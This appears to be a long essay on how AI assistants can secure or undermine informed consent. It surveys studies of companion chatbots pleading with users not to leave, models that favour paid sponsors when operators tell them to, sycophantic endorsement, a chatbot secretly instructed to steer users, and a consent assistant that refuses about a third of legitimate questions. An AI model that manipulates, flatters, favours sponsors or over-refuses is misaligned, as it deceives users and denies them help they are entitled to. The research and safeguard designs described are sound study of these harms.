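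The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps evidently don't have to manipulate users who want to leave. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference to Flourish's purpose, since it is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras. But Flourish also offers a single supportive companion, while on three of the other apps the researchers picked from popular characters, some of which may have been written to be clingy. On Klenk's account of manipulation, it matters why the other companies kept such replies, and the audit can't show that.

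The replies keep people talking. In an experiment with 1,161 American adults, those who got a neutral goodbye stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those whose chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to tell them stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026). A minute and a half of chat does little harm, but the experiment shows that an operator can't treat continued use as a sign that people wanted to continue.

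Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, studied whole apps rather than single replies. In November 2025 they followed a script through five companion apps, from signing up to cancelling a paid subscription, and recorded 276 dark patterns, meaning designs that steer users' choices or information to benefit the company at the user's expense. A typical one was a large "subscribe" button beside a small X for declining. Four of the five apps gave unclear information on how to unsubscribe.

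The researchers also told each app's character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most of the characters expressed sadness or asked for a reason, and the one in Nomi replied, "Wait, please don't go!" The researchers sent only one such message per app, so the results can't give a rate for such replies. The count of 276 dark patterns isn't a rate either, because an app with more screens has more places for them. The annotators also sometimes disagreed about when ordinary marketing becomes a dark pattern.

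### Recommendations and who pays for them

Chatbots differ greatly in how much they sound like a personal adviser. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 product questions written by real users to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google Search, asking each system every question three times. When ChatGPT recommended something, it stated a preference in the first person ("my pick") 79 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called some product the best in 73 percent of these answers, compared with 43 percent for Gemini and 48 percent for AI Overviews.

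None of this shows that anyone paid for a recommendation, though ChatGPT does carry ads. SE Ranking, which sells search marketing tools, found ads on 26 percent of 50,006 commercial prompts in its 2026 study *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. OpenAI says it labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answer and doesn't let them influence it. The study is consistent with that, since in 96 percent of placements the advertiser was not among the answer's sources. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no public documentation of any working system that auctions places inside the answer itself.

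In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an operator does ask for this. They told 23 models to favour a sponsor and had them choose between two flights, with the sponsored one costing nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, about 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. The marketing firm Goodie notes that the instruction was only a soft suggestion. An operator of the flight-booking agent could therefore have got many of these models to favour a sponsor often, with very little effort.

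Users may be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a short request from the user removed every model's preference for the sponsor, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Such a request helps only people who suspect a problem and know what to ask for.

Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, so their results show what models will do when told to, not how any deployed booking service behaves. To study deployed services, auditors have to test the version that consumers use. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to ChatGPT's website and to OpenAI's service for developers within a fraction of a second, the two answers shared only 12 percent of their source websites. Auditors should also repeat questions, because for 27 to 40 percent of questions, depending on the system, at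 least one of the three answers differed from the others in whether it called a product the best.

### Agreement with the user's own view

An assistant can also influence a decision by endorsing whatever the user already thinks, which is known as sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models accounts people had written of their own behaviour. The models endorsed the behaviour about 50 percent more often than human respondents did. They also sided with the writer in 51 percent of the cases taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Reddit users can be wrong, but harsh judgments alone can't easily explain so large a gap. The results may not carry over from everyday conflicts, such as a quarrel with a flatmate, to decisions about surgery.

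Sycophancy can be hard to detect in consent decisions because it has no fixed direction. If the spinal patient mentions that she is leaning towards or against surgery, the assistant may give her reasons for the choice she already favours. The hospital's acceptance rate might not change, and Marteau's measure could also miss the problem if patients reported their attitudes only after the chat.

Training on user ratings can make an AI system more flattering. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. It later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that early tests with users had looked good. A hospital that trained its assistant on patient satisfaction could make the same mistake.

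### Consent documents in trials that involve AI

People may also consent to care without learning that it involves AI. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (Su, Xiao and colleagues, Journal of Medical Internet Research, July 2026) examined 114 consent documents from trials listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry. Only 42 percent of the documents disclosed what type of AI the trial used or what it was for. Of the public registry entries, 70 percent described the AI method, so in some trials anyone reading the registry could learn more about the AI than a participant reading the consent form.

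The documents were also hard to read. Su and colleagues used the SMOG index, which estimates the school grade a reader needs from the number of words with three or more syllables. The standard formula is:

grade = 1.0430 × √(long words × 30 / sentences) + 3.1291

The limit for reading level was grade 13, the start of college, which a document reaches at about three long words per sentence. Documents also had to be under 15,000 characters, or about ten minutes' reading. Only 16 of the 114 documents (14 percent) met both conditions. Forms for trials with riskier uses of AI were no easier to read than the rest.

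As with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, a form can improve its score by leaving things out, including the phrase "artificial intelligence", because both words are long. More seriously, 21 documents mentioned no risks, and only four let participants choose what would happen to their data if they withdrew.

How much the missing information matters depends on what the AI did. Su and colleagues rated 54 percent of the trials as low risk, and a participant may care little whether software helped sort the data afterwards. Staff may also have explained the AI in person, and the registry's copies of the forms may differ from the final versions. Nobody tested what participants understood, so the audit measures only disclosure.

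### Proving consent under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the burden of proof on the party that relies on consent. A company that asks for consent must use clear and plain language and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Ma and colleagues note that the company doesn't have to prove that the person understood. The company behind the homework app could therefore largely meet its burden with a record of what the page displayed and when the parent clicked.

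In 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of the companion app Replika, €5 million without needing to show what any user had understood, or what users would have done if the app's privacy policy had been better. The authority found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that the app did not verify ages although Luka said it excluded minors. It relied on the policy's wording and on technical checks of the app, which also found faults in the age verification that Luka added later.

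Outsiders can collect the same kind of evidence, which makes such cases practical to bring. Rauh and colleagues found similar problems in other companion apps by reading their policies. Linky and Nomi, for example, reserved the right to use data for "any purpose", although the GDPR requires companies to limit its use to specified purposes. But this kind of evidence is better for showing failures of disclosure than for showing manipulation, such as the pleading farewell from Nomi's character, which no privacy policy mentions.

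### Bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans manipulation by AI systems only under narrow conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. They must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

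A companion app that keeps someone talking for another minute would probably not meet Article 5's last condition, significant harm, unless those minutes added up to something much worse. A hospital assistant that frightened patients into unnecessary surgery could well meet it. If the surgery was likely to help, the only harm would be a process harm, and Article 5 would probably not apply, even though the patient's consent might be void. Akbulut and colleagues chose to measure influence that falls short of significant harm, partly because small harms to many people may add up to a large harm to society.

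European consumer law covers some of the lesser cases through its ban on misleading and aggressive commercial practices. The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices and a law on online subscriptions. That law requires sellers to disclose the important terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to cancel. Under California's privacy law, agreement obtained through dark patterns doesn't count as consent.

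In the FTC's largest case of this kind, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. The evidence included Amazon's page designs and employees' messages about the problem, one of which called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". The settlement forbids Amazon from labelling the button for declining Prime "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The case involved no chatbot, but an AI agent that worded the choice this way in conversation would raise the same issue. Investigators would find it harder to document because the wording could differ for every customer.

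### What users would have chosen otherwise

Article 5 applies a test of whether people made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and audits can hardly ever establish that. GPT-4o wrote the goodbyes sent to the companion apps, so no real user was deciding whether to leave. Researchers who weren't going to buy anything asked the questions about flights and phones. Anthropic's approval figures do come from real users, but they don't show which commands those users would have refused if they had read them more carefully.

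The Amazon settlement handled this by using low usage as a rough substitute. It automatically refunds people who joined through one of the disputed pages and then hardly used Prime, on the assumption that they probably had not meant to join. This misses people who were tricked into joining but then used the service, and it includes some who wanted Prime but forgot about it. Such errors are tolerable when the refund is a few dozen dollars. No comparable test exists for the spinal patient, because the fact that she had the operation doesn't show whether she would have refused it after a fairer explanation.

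Companies can find out much more easily. The developer of a companion app could give a random half of its users a plain goodbye and see how many stay, and the flight-booking company could test two payment prompts the same way. Many software companies run such tests routinely, but outsiders seldom see the results. That may begin to change in Europe, where the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. The designation makes it subject to independent audits and to rules on giving researchers access to data.

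## Designs for an AI intermediary that secures informed decisions

Bioethicists and software researchers have published several designs for AI intermediaries meant to help people decide well, whatever they choose. Most have not been built, and the working systems have had little testing with people facing a real decision.

Allen and colleagues describe five ways to use an LLM in consent to research:

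| Arrangement | What the person gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LLM as a supplement | The usual information sheet and talk with a researcher, plus an LLM | Researchers must learn the system and check its answers |
| LLM replaces the sheet | An LLM and a talk with a researcher | Rules often require approved wording and a copy to keep |
| LLM replaces the talk | The sheet and an LLM | Nobody sees that the person looks hesitant or confused |
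| LLM replaces both | Only an LLM | No human safeguard |
| Hybrid | A first talk with a researcher, then the usual process, the LLM or both | Most work for researchers and ethics boards |

They prefer the hybrid, in which a researcher first checks that the person is willing to consider the trial. People who choose the LLM can question it for as long as they like and sign the consent form on the same platform. The LLM writes each person a personal information sheet, adding any required facts that the conversation did not cover, and sends the researcher a report on what the person asked and whether they seemed confused. The ethics board approves a basic script in advance and later audits a random sample of transcripts.

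In this design, people choose whether to have a follow-up talk with a researcher, but those who have misunderstood something may not know that they need one. *Perceived barriers to assessing understanding and appreciation of informed consent* notes that participants and research staff often overestimate how much participants understand. The personal sheet should also reach people before they sign, since learning about a missing risk afterwards helps little.

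Random audits are better at finding common faults than at protecting individuals. Suppose ten of 1,000 conversations contain a serious error and an auditor reads a random 5 percent. The auditor has only about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing at least one of the ten. Somebody therefore needs to check each person's understanding before accepting their consent, even if nobody reads every transcript.

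### Rules against wording that recruits

When researchers told ChatGPT-5 to nudge readers towards a cancer trial, it left out serious risks. The same researchers proposed five safeguards, which TU Braunschweig's *Can AI keep informed consent neutral?* (2026) lists:

- Make neutral communication the default.
- Control prompts formally and prohibit framing meant to recruit.
- Have independent reviewers examine how developers tune the model.
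- Make the system open to audit, with ethics committees documenting prompts, outputs and safeguards.
- Set out explicitly which kinds of intervention are permissible.

Reviewing the model's tuning is important because training can bias the model towards recruitment even when the prompt looks harmless. Hackenburg and colleagues made models more persuasive through post-training, and an ethics board that read only the prompt would miss such a change.

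The ban on recruitment framing needs a clear boundary. *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting*, which concerns the use of LLMs to encourage people to join trials, notes that long or complex explanations can put older adults off. If more people join because the writing is clearer, nobody has manipulated them. But a team that keeps whichever version enrols the most people is selecting for agreement. An auditor could ask which result the team used to choose between versions.

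### Children and repeated requests

In children's care, the patient may not be the person with authority to decide. *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* (Allen, Earp and Wilkinson, 2025) proposes a different process for each level of legal capacity in England and Wales. Parents decide for young children, who still get an explanation suited to their age. Children under 16 who are mature enough to consent for themselves would choose whether to involve their parents in the LLM conversations. The system would treat 16- and 17-year-olds as capable of deciding unless a clinician found otherwise.

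An assistant may explain the reasons for a treatment while a young person is deciding. But Allen and colleagues argue that repeatedly asking a capable young person to reconsider an informed refusal would probably be coercive, especially since software can keep asking indefinitely. After an informed refusal by a young person or an adult, the assistant should record the reasons and pass them to a clinician instead of asking again.

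The paper also includes explanations that ChatGPT wrote for children aged eight and twelve about an endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the body. The one for the eight-year-old says that the child might get sleepy "so it doesn't hurt at all", and the one for the twelve-year-old calls the procedure "quick and safe". Neither mentions any risk, so a child could understand everything in them and still not know that something might go wrong.

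### Warnings during the conversation

The best-tested of these designs warns people about manipulation as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 American adults ask a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful view. After its third reply, 238 of them saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and people could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

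People without warnings moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's view, compared with 3.3 for people with warnings, a reduction of 78 percent. After allowing for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95 percent confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). The warnings made people trust the chatbot less, but both groups became about 11 points more confident in their own beliefs. Even with the warnings, people challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 percent of their messages.

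The tags came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which patients at a hospital could not see. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately, and an LLM classifier barely agreed with them. So the interface currently needs cooperation from an operator who knows about the manipulation and could remove it. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the results also don't show whether false alarms would make people reject honest advice.

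Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot" that reassures people it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system. A credible warning during a consent conversation should therefore stop the process and bring in a human.

### A conversation about a drug trial

Suppose that, before deciding on surgery, the spinal patient gets an invitation to a 12-week trial of a new drug for her pain. Half the participants will get the drug and half a placebo. The trial and its figures are invented to show how an assistant could combine these proposals.

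The assistant begins by telling the patient that the clinic is asking her permission to enrol her in research, that a drug company is paying for it, and that both want participants. It also tells her who runs the assistant, who will read the conversation, and that refusing won't affect her usual care. The case for this step rests mainly on reasoning rather than evidence. She has to know what she is permitting, and she can judge the assistant's explanation better if she knows who benefits if she agrees. The DISARM experiment offers indirect support, although its participants learned about the chatbot's aims along with several other warnings.

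The assistant next gives the benefits and risks as counts out of 100. Severe dizziness affects 12 of 100 people on the drug and 4 of 100 on placebo. Chance decides which one she gets, so about 8 of every 100 people who join will have severe dizziness, 6 of the 50 on the drug and 2 of the 50 on placebo. Pain falls by at least half for 40 of 100 people on the drug and 30 of 100 on placebo, which works out to 35 of every 100 who join. If a danger affects one person in 1,000, the assistant gives that figure instead of rounding it to zero. Trials support this step. Decision aids gave people a more accurate idea of risks, and pictographs improved comprehension, but those trials used prepared materials rather than a chat.

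The assistant then asks what matters to her. She drives a delivery van, so dizziness could cost her several weeks' pay. The assistant points out that she won't know which tablet she is taking and suggests asking the clinic whether she could drive during the trial. Trials of decision aids also support asking people what matters to them, but the aids combined these questions with better information, so the trials can't show how much the questions helped.

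When the assistant asks a patient to explain the trial in her own words, she writes that the doctors will work out which tablet suits her and swap it if she gets dizzy. The assistant tells her that a computer assigns the tablets by chance and that she can stop taking part but can't choose the other tablet. It then asks what would happen to her tablets if her pain got worse in the second week, which she can't answer by copying the correction. Trials in which people retook a quiz after making mistakes give some support to this step, but an LLM's ability to judge free answers needs to be tested separately.

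She now sees three buttons of the same size: "join", "don't join" and "decide later". If she refuses, the assistant confirms her answer and doesn't ask her to reconsider. This is fair, but the case for it rests on argument rather than evidence. Telling people that they could refuse made no significant difference in Sommers and Bohns's experiment, so equal buttons may not remove the pressure either.

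The assistant also offers a call with a nurse who isn't recruiting for the trial, and waits two days before accepting a yes. One trial found that a nurse's phone call improved understanding, but that nurse called everyone in the group, and an offer helps only people who accept it. The argument for waiting is that persuasion fades and the patient can talk to her family. Neither trials nor arguments support choosing two days rather than one or seven.

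Finally, for accountability, the system saves the transcript and the model's version and instructions, and gives her a copy of the conversation. It also keeps records of refusals so that auditors can see how it treats people who say no. Recording may make her less willing to admit doubts, so she needs to know from the start who will read the transcript.

### Separating the explainer from the party that wants a yes

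The drug company has good reasons to provide the explanation itself. It knows the drug best, and it should answer for missing or false information. An outside organization might know less, make more mistakes and add to the cost.

These are reasons for the company to supply the facts, but not for it to control the assistant. An independent body could control the prompts, training and performance targets, while the company remained responsible for the accuracy of what it supplied. The body's fee should not depend on how many people enrol. The body would also need to watch for a bias against enrolment, since an organization blamed only when a participant is harmed has a reason to make every trial sound dangerous.

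Other settings allow simpler forms of separation. A bank could show its own payment screen with the airline, the price and the refund terms, instead of letting the flight-booking agent write the request for approval. An app store could explain the homework app's data terms. But the bank may earn money from the payment, and the store from the app, so neither is necessarily independent.

Separating the assistant from the party seeking consent is most valuable when the decision is hard to reverse and that party gains a lot from agreement. If separation costs too much, a hospital could still bar its recruitment team from changing the assistant's instructions or seeing how often people consent after using it.

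### Whether the system should recommend an answer

*RESPECT* describes a consent assistant that is meant to refuse any question about whether to take part. In tests, it refused 97 of 100 questions that it should not answer, including misleading and out-of-scope ones, but answered only about 25 of the 36 that it should. GPT-4o-mini, working directly from the consent form, refused 90 and answered all 36, so the assistant's extra caution stopped seven more bad answers but blocked about 11 good ones. No prospective participants have yet tried it, so the figures don't show how people react to a refusal.

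When its filter rejects a question, the system replies that it doesn't know the answer and refers the person to the study team. That is a poor reply to "should I join?", because it suggests that the answer is a fact the system lacks. It would be more honest for the system to say that it doesn't recommend for or against joining, and then help the person compare the options.

In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) suggest letting patients choose how an AI talks to them. It could provide facts, help them work out what they value, discuss which values they should prioritize, or tell them what to do. GPT-4 imitated each style in invented conversations about the same case of breast cancer. In the directive conversation, it recommended removing the breast, while the conversation about which values to prioritize ended with the choice to remove only the tumour.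 GPT-4 also wrote the patient's lines, so this doesn't show that style alone changed the advice. But patients who choose a style may also be partly choosing a treatment without realizing it.

Zohny and colleagues also warn that patients may choose a style that reinforces their existing beliefs. They suggest explaining the drawbacks of each style, and perhaps having another LLM check whether persuasion has become manipulation.

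An assistant run by the party seeking consent should not recommend consenting, even if the patient asks for its advice. Its operator has too much to gain, and she can't easily tell whether it would give the same advice if its operator had nothing to gain. An independent adviser can make a recommendation if she sincerely asks for one, because refusing may leave her less able to decide. It should base the recommendation on what she has said matters to her, give the best reason against it, and say which fact or preference would change it.

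### Neutral wording when every wording frames

Rudra and colleagues want neutrality as the default, but Allen and colleagues, in their paper on children, think it would be misleading to call an LLM strictly neutral. An assistant must choose which fact to put first and how much detail to give. Even plain information can help recruit people. *Ethical Issues in Social Media Recruitment for Clinical Studies* uses a scheme that lists simply providing information as one of three ways to nudge people into research, with the drawback that it may recruit fewer people than the other two.

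One alternative is to permit some influence but make researchers declare it. *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* argues that influence through behavioural techniques can be acceptable if researchers analyse their recruitment strategies and tell the ethics committee beforehand. That would help the committee, but the patient also needs to know, because a technique declared only to the committee can still exploit her biases.

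Allen and colleagues propose a different rule of thumb, that an LLM should be no more and no less persuasive than a human seeking consent. But it is hard to decide which human should set the standard. A recruiter with a monthly target may press people harder than a nurse with no stake in the trial, and copying the average of the two would build some of the recruiter's pressure into the software.

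Neutrality can still be a useful standard if it means treating the options alike. The assistant can use the same format for benefits and harms, spend similar effort on each option, and vary which one it mentions first. Developers can then test whether people's choices change between two equally accurate versions. In some cases the wording may matter little. *Messaging modality and content for recruitment of research participants* (Gouda, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which the content of invitations made no significant difference to engagement overall, although altruistic messages worked better on younger people. Engaging with an invitation is a much smaller step than consenting, so developers still need to test the consent conversation.

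### When a failed test should stop consent

Several studies already require people to pass a test. In *Optimizing the HIV/AIDS informed consent process in India*, women had to answer six of eight questions adequately (75 percent, though the paper reports 80) before agreeing to HIV screening. A counsellor asked the questions and could correct remaining mistakes before the women signed. *Using iterative learning to improve understanding during the informed consent process* describes a South African genetics study in which nurses re-explained missed points, often in different words, and gave people the test up to four times. This took 15 to 30 minutes.

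The main argument for gating is that it stops researchers from relying on consent they have reason to think is uninformed. It also gives them a reason to explain things well, because they lose a participant each time someone fails. But it gives them an equally good reason to write easy questions, so someone independent should choose the questions.

The main argument against a comprehension test is that it can exclude people who understand enough. If someone has a 90 percent chance of answering each of four questions correctly and must get all four right, their chance of failing is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, assuming the answers are independent. With a complete second attempt, the chance of failing both is about 12 percent. People who read slowly or get nervous would do worse, even if they could explain the trial to a friend.

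In the *Mental and Substance Use Disorders Prevalence Study*, interviewers ended 181 interviews after people failed a knowledge check or a short cognitive test. Of these, 155 were with people outside ordinary households. Stopping protected any who could not consent. But researchers who exclude many people this way may learn less about those they most need to reach.

Researchers also have little basis for setting a pass mark. *Toward an open access genomics database of South Africans* observes that three established questionnaires offer little guidance on how to use their scores when recruiting. *An adapted instrument to assess informed consent comprehension among youth and parents* suggests that participants should have to understand the risks better when the risks are greater. On that view, the drug trial should require a better understanding of risks than a survey about sleep.

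People who fail a comprehension test could get help before being excluded. The *HOME protocol for a national online survey of people who inject drugs* requires perfect answers to four questions, but also uses them to find people who need help from staff. The assistant could require the spinal patient to understand the few facts that matter most, such as the role of chance and the most serious danger, and let her answer aloud or with a relative's help. If she still had a fact wrong, a person would talk to her, and the trial should enrol her only once that mistake was resolved. It shouldn't exclude her for forgetting minor details, such as the number of blood tests.

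The same rule would be excessive for a refundable plane ticket. It also requires caution in medical treatment, because someone excluded from surgery may remain in pain, while people excluded from a trial usually still receive ordinary care.

### Sympathy from a machine

A frightened patient may find it easier to listen to a sympathetic assistant. Rudra, Balke and colleagues nevertheless argue in *Large language models for surgical informed consent* that LLMs should not simulate an emotional connection, which they call active empathy. They would allow passive empathy, in which the system recognizes signs of fear or uncertainty and alerts a clinician.

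Their worry is reasonable, since Xiao and colleagues' friendly chatbot raised people's trust without giving them any new reason for it. A patient could mistake warmth for evidence that the trial is safe. She may also feel that refusing is unkind if the assistant says it would be sad to see her miss the chance to join.

Patients may stop asking questions if an assistant is cold, but sympathy isn't the only way to put them at ease. Zohny and colleagues cite a study of health interviews in which people were less afraid to disclose things when they believed they were talking to a computer than when they believed a human was operating it. This suggests that a feeling of privacy can help people be open even when the assistant shows no emotion.

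An assistant can acknowledge that a decision is difficult without claiming to feel anything. Its tone should be the same whether the patient agrees or refuses. Its use of emotion detection also needs limits, because a system that can detect anxiety could time its request for when a patient is least able to refuse. If the assistant detects distress, it should pause the request for consent and alert a clinician. The recruitment team should never see this information.

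### The case against removing clinicians

The strictest proposal is to keep persuasive AI out of consent. Allen and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Bard that calls for banning it from consent to drug trials on the grounds that its influence is incompatible with voluntary consent. *On the risks of depersonalizing consent and the safe implementation of LLMs* (Hildebrand, 2025) gives reasons for caution other than persuasion. It argues that a conscientious clinician with the right training can help patients who may face pressure from relatives, need flexibility that an LLM lacks, or lose comfort and trust without human empathy.

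Family pressure is the hardest of these for software to handle. If the spinal patient's husband answers every question for her, a surgeon can ask to speak to her alone, but a chatbot may be unable to detect that he is holding the phone. Allen and colleagues suggest watching for signs such as requests to change earlier answers after talking to family. These signs are worth passing on to a clinician, who would still have to find out what had happened, because people also change their minds for good reasons after talking to relatives.

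Defenders of AI reply that patients often don't get the conscientious clinician Hildebrand describes. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) begins its case for delegating consent to an LLM by noting that surgeons routinely delegate much of it to junior doctors, who often lack the time and knowledge to do it well. A well-tested assistant that doesn't rush could leave people better informed than a hurried conversation does. Clinicians can also pressure patients themselves.

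That is a strong argument for letting AI do much of the explaining, but a weaker one for removing the clinician. Dababneh and colleagues see AI as a supplement under human oversight. Koliou and colleagues argue that AI can't establish capacity, voluntariness or final authorization. They propose five levels of use, with more safeguards as the system's influence on care increases. More accurate models would make fewer factual errors, but they wouldn't settle who notices the husband or who is responsible for a mistake.

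A clinician who only clicks "approve" on a summary adds little. Before an operation, the surgeon should ask the patient privately what she expects to happen and whether anyone has pressured her. The surgeon may have more time for these questions if the assistant has already explained the routine details well. For a lower-stakes decision, such as buying a refundable ticket, a quick way to reach a person is probably enough.

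### A trial that could tell informed decisions from compliance

A trial of these designs should first use volunteers who imagine being invited to the drug trial, because researchers can then change the facts without endangering anyone. Each volunteer would get an ordinary consent form, the explainer described above, or an assistant with instructions to get a yes. Researchers would also randomly set the risk of serious liver damage at either 1 in 100 or 20 in 100. If people are using the information, many more should agree when the risk is low. The results might look like this:

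| | Agree at 1 in 100 | Agree at 20 in 100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary form | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Explainer | 65% | 30% | 35 points |
| Assistant seeking a yes | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

In this invented result, the assistant seeking a yes gets the most agreement, but the size of the risk hardly affects what people decide. With the explainer, the higher risk lowers agreement by 25 points more than with the form. An assistant that simply frightened people could also produce a large fall, so researchers should vary the drug's benefit too. With a good explainer, people should be more willing to join when the benefit is larger.

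Comparing how much acceptance drops under two systems as risk rises takes more people than comparing two acceptance rates. If about half of each group agrees, the standard error of the difference between the two drops is roughly 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people in each group. Researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a gap of 20 points with that probability therefore requires (2.8/0.20)², or 196 people per group, and 1,176 people across the six groups in the table. Varying the benefit too would require more.

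A second stage would involve patients deciding whether to join a real, low-risk drug trial. Researchers can't ethically give these patients a manipulative assistant or tell them about invented risks. But they could compare the usual form and staff conversation alone, the same process plus the explainer, and the same process plus an interactive document that takes as long as the explainer. Comparing the last two would show whether any benefit came from talking with the explainer or just from spending more time on the material.

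Before the explanation, researchers would record what each patient wants and why. Before the patient decides, independent assessors who don't know which version she used would test her understanding by asking her to explain the benefits, risks and alternatives in her own words. The analysis should include people who refuse and people who abandon the process. It should also include enough people with little schooling or poor reading skills to show whether the explainer helps them or leads them to quit.

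Two days later, someone outside the trial team would privately contact all the patients, including those who had refused, and ask them to choose again. Neither answer would be the default, and the second answer would determine enrolment. If patients who had used the explainer were more likely to change a yes to a no than patients in the other groups, the explainer may have produced compliance that faded after the conversation ended. Some people would change their minds for good reasons, such as a talk with their family, but random assignment should make such reasons about equally common in every group.

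Patients who joined would need further follow-up, because they can leave the trial only if they remember that they may. In *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants*, Chaisson, Kass and colleagues (2011) gave people in a tuberculosis prevention trial in Botswana a 20-question true-or-false quiz every six months. In the 12-week drug trial, patients could be quizzed halfway through and at the end, and asked privately whether they had wanted to leave but felt unable to. The researchers should decide before the study begins that a higher acceptance rate will not count as success.
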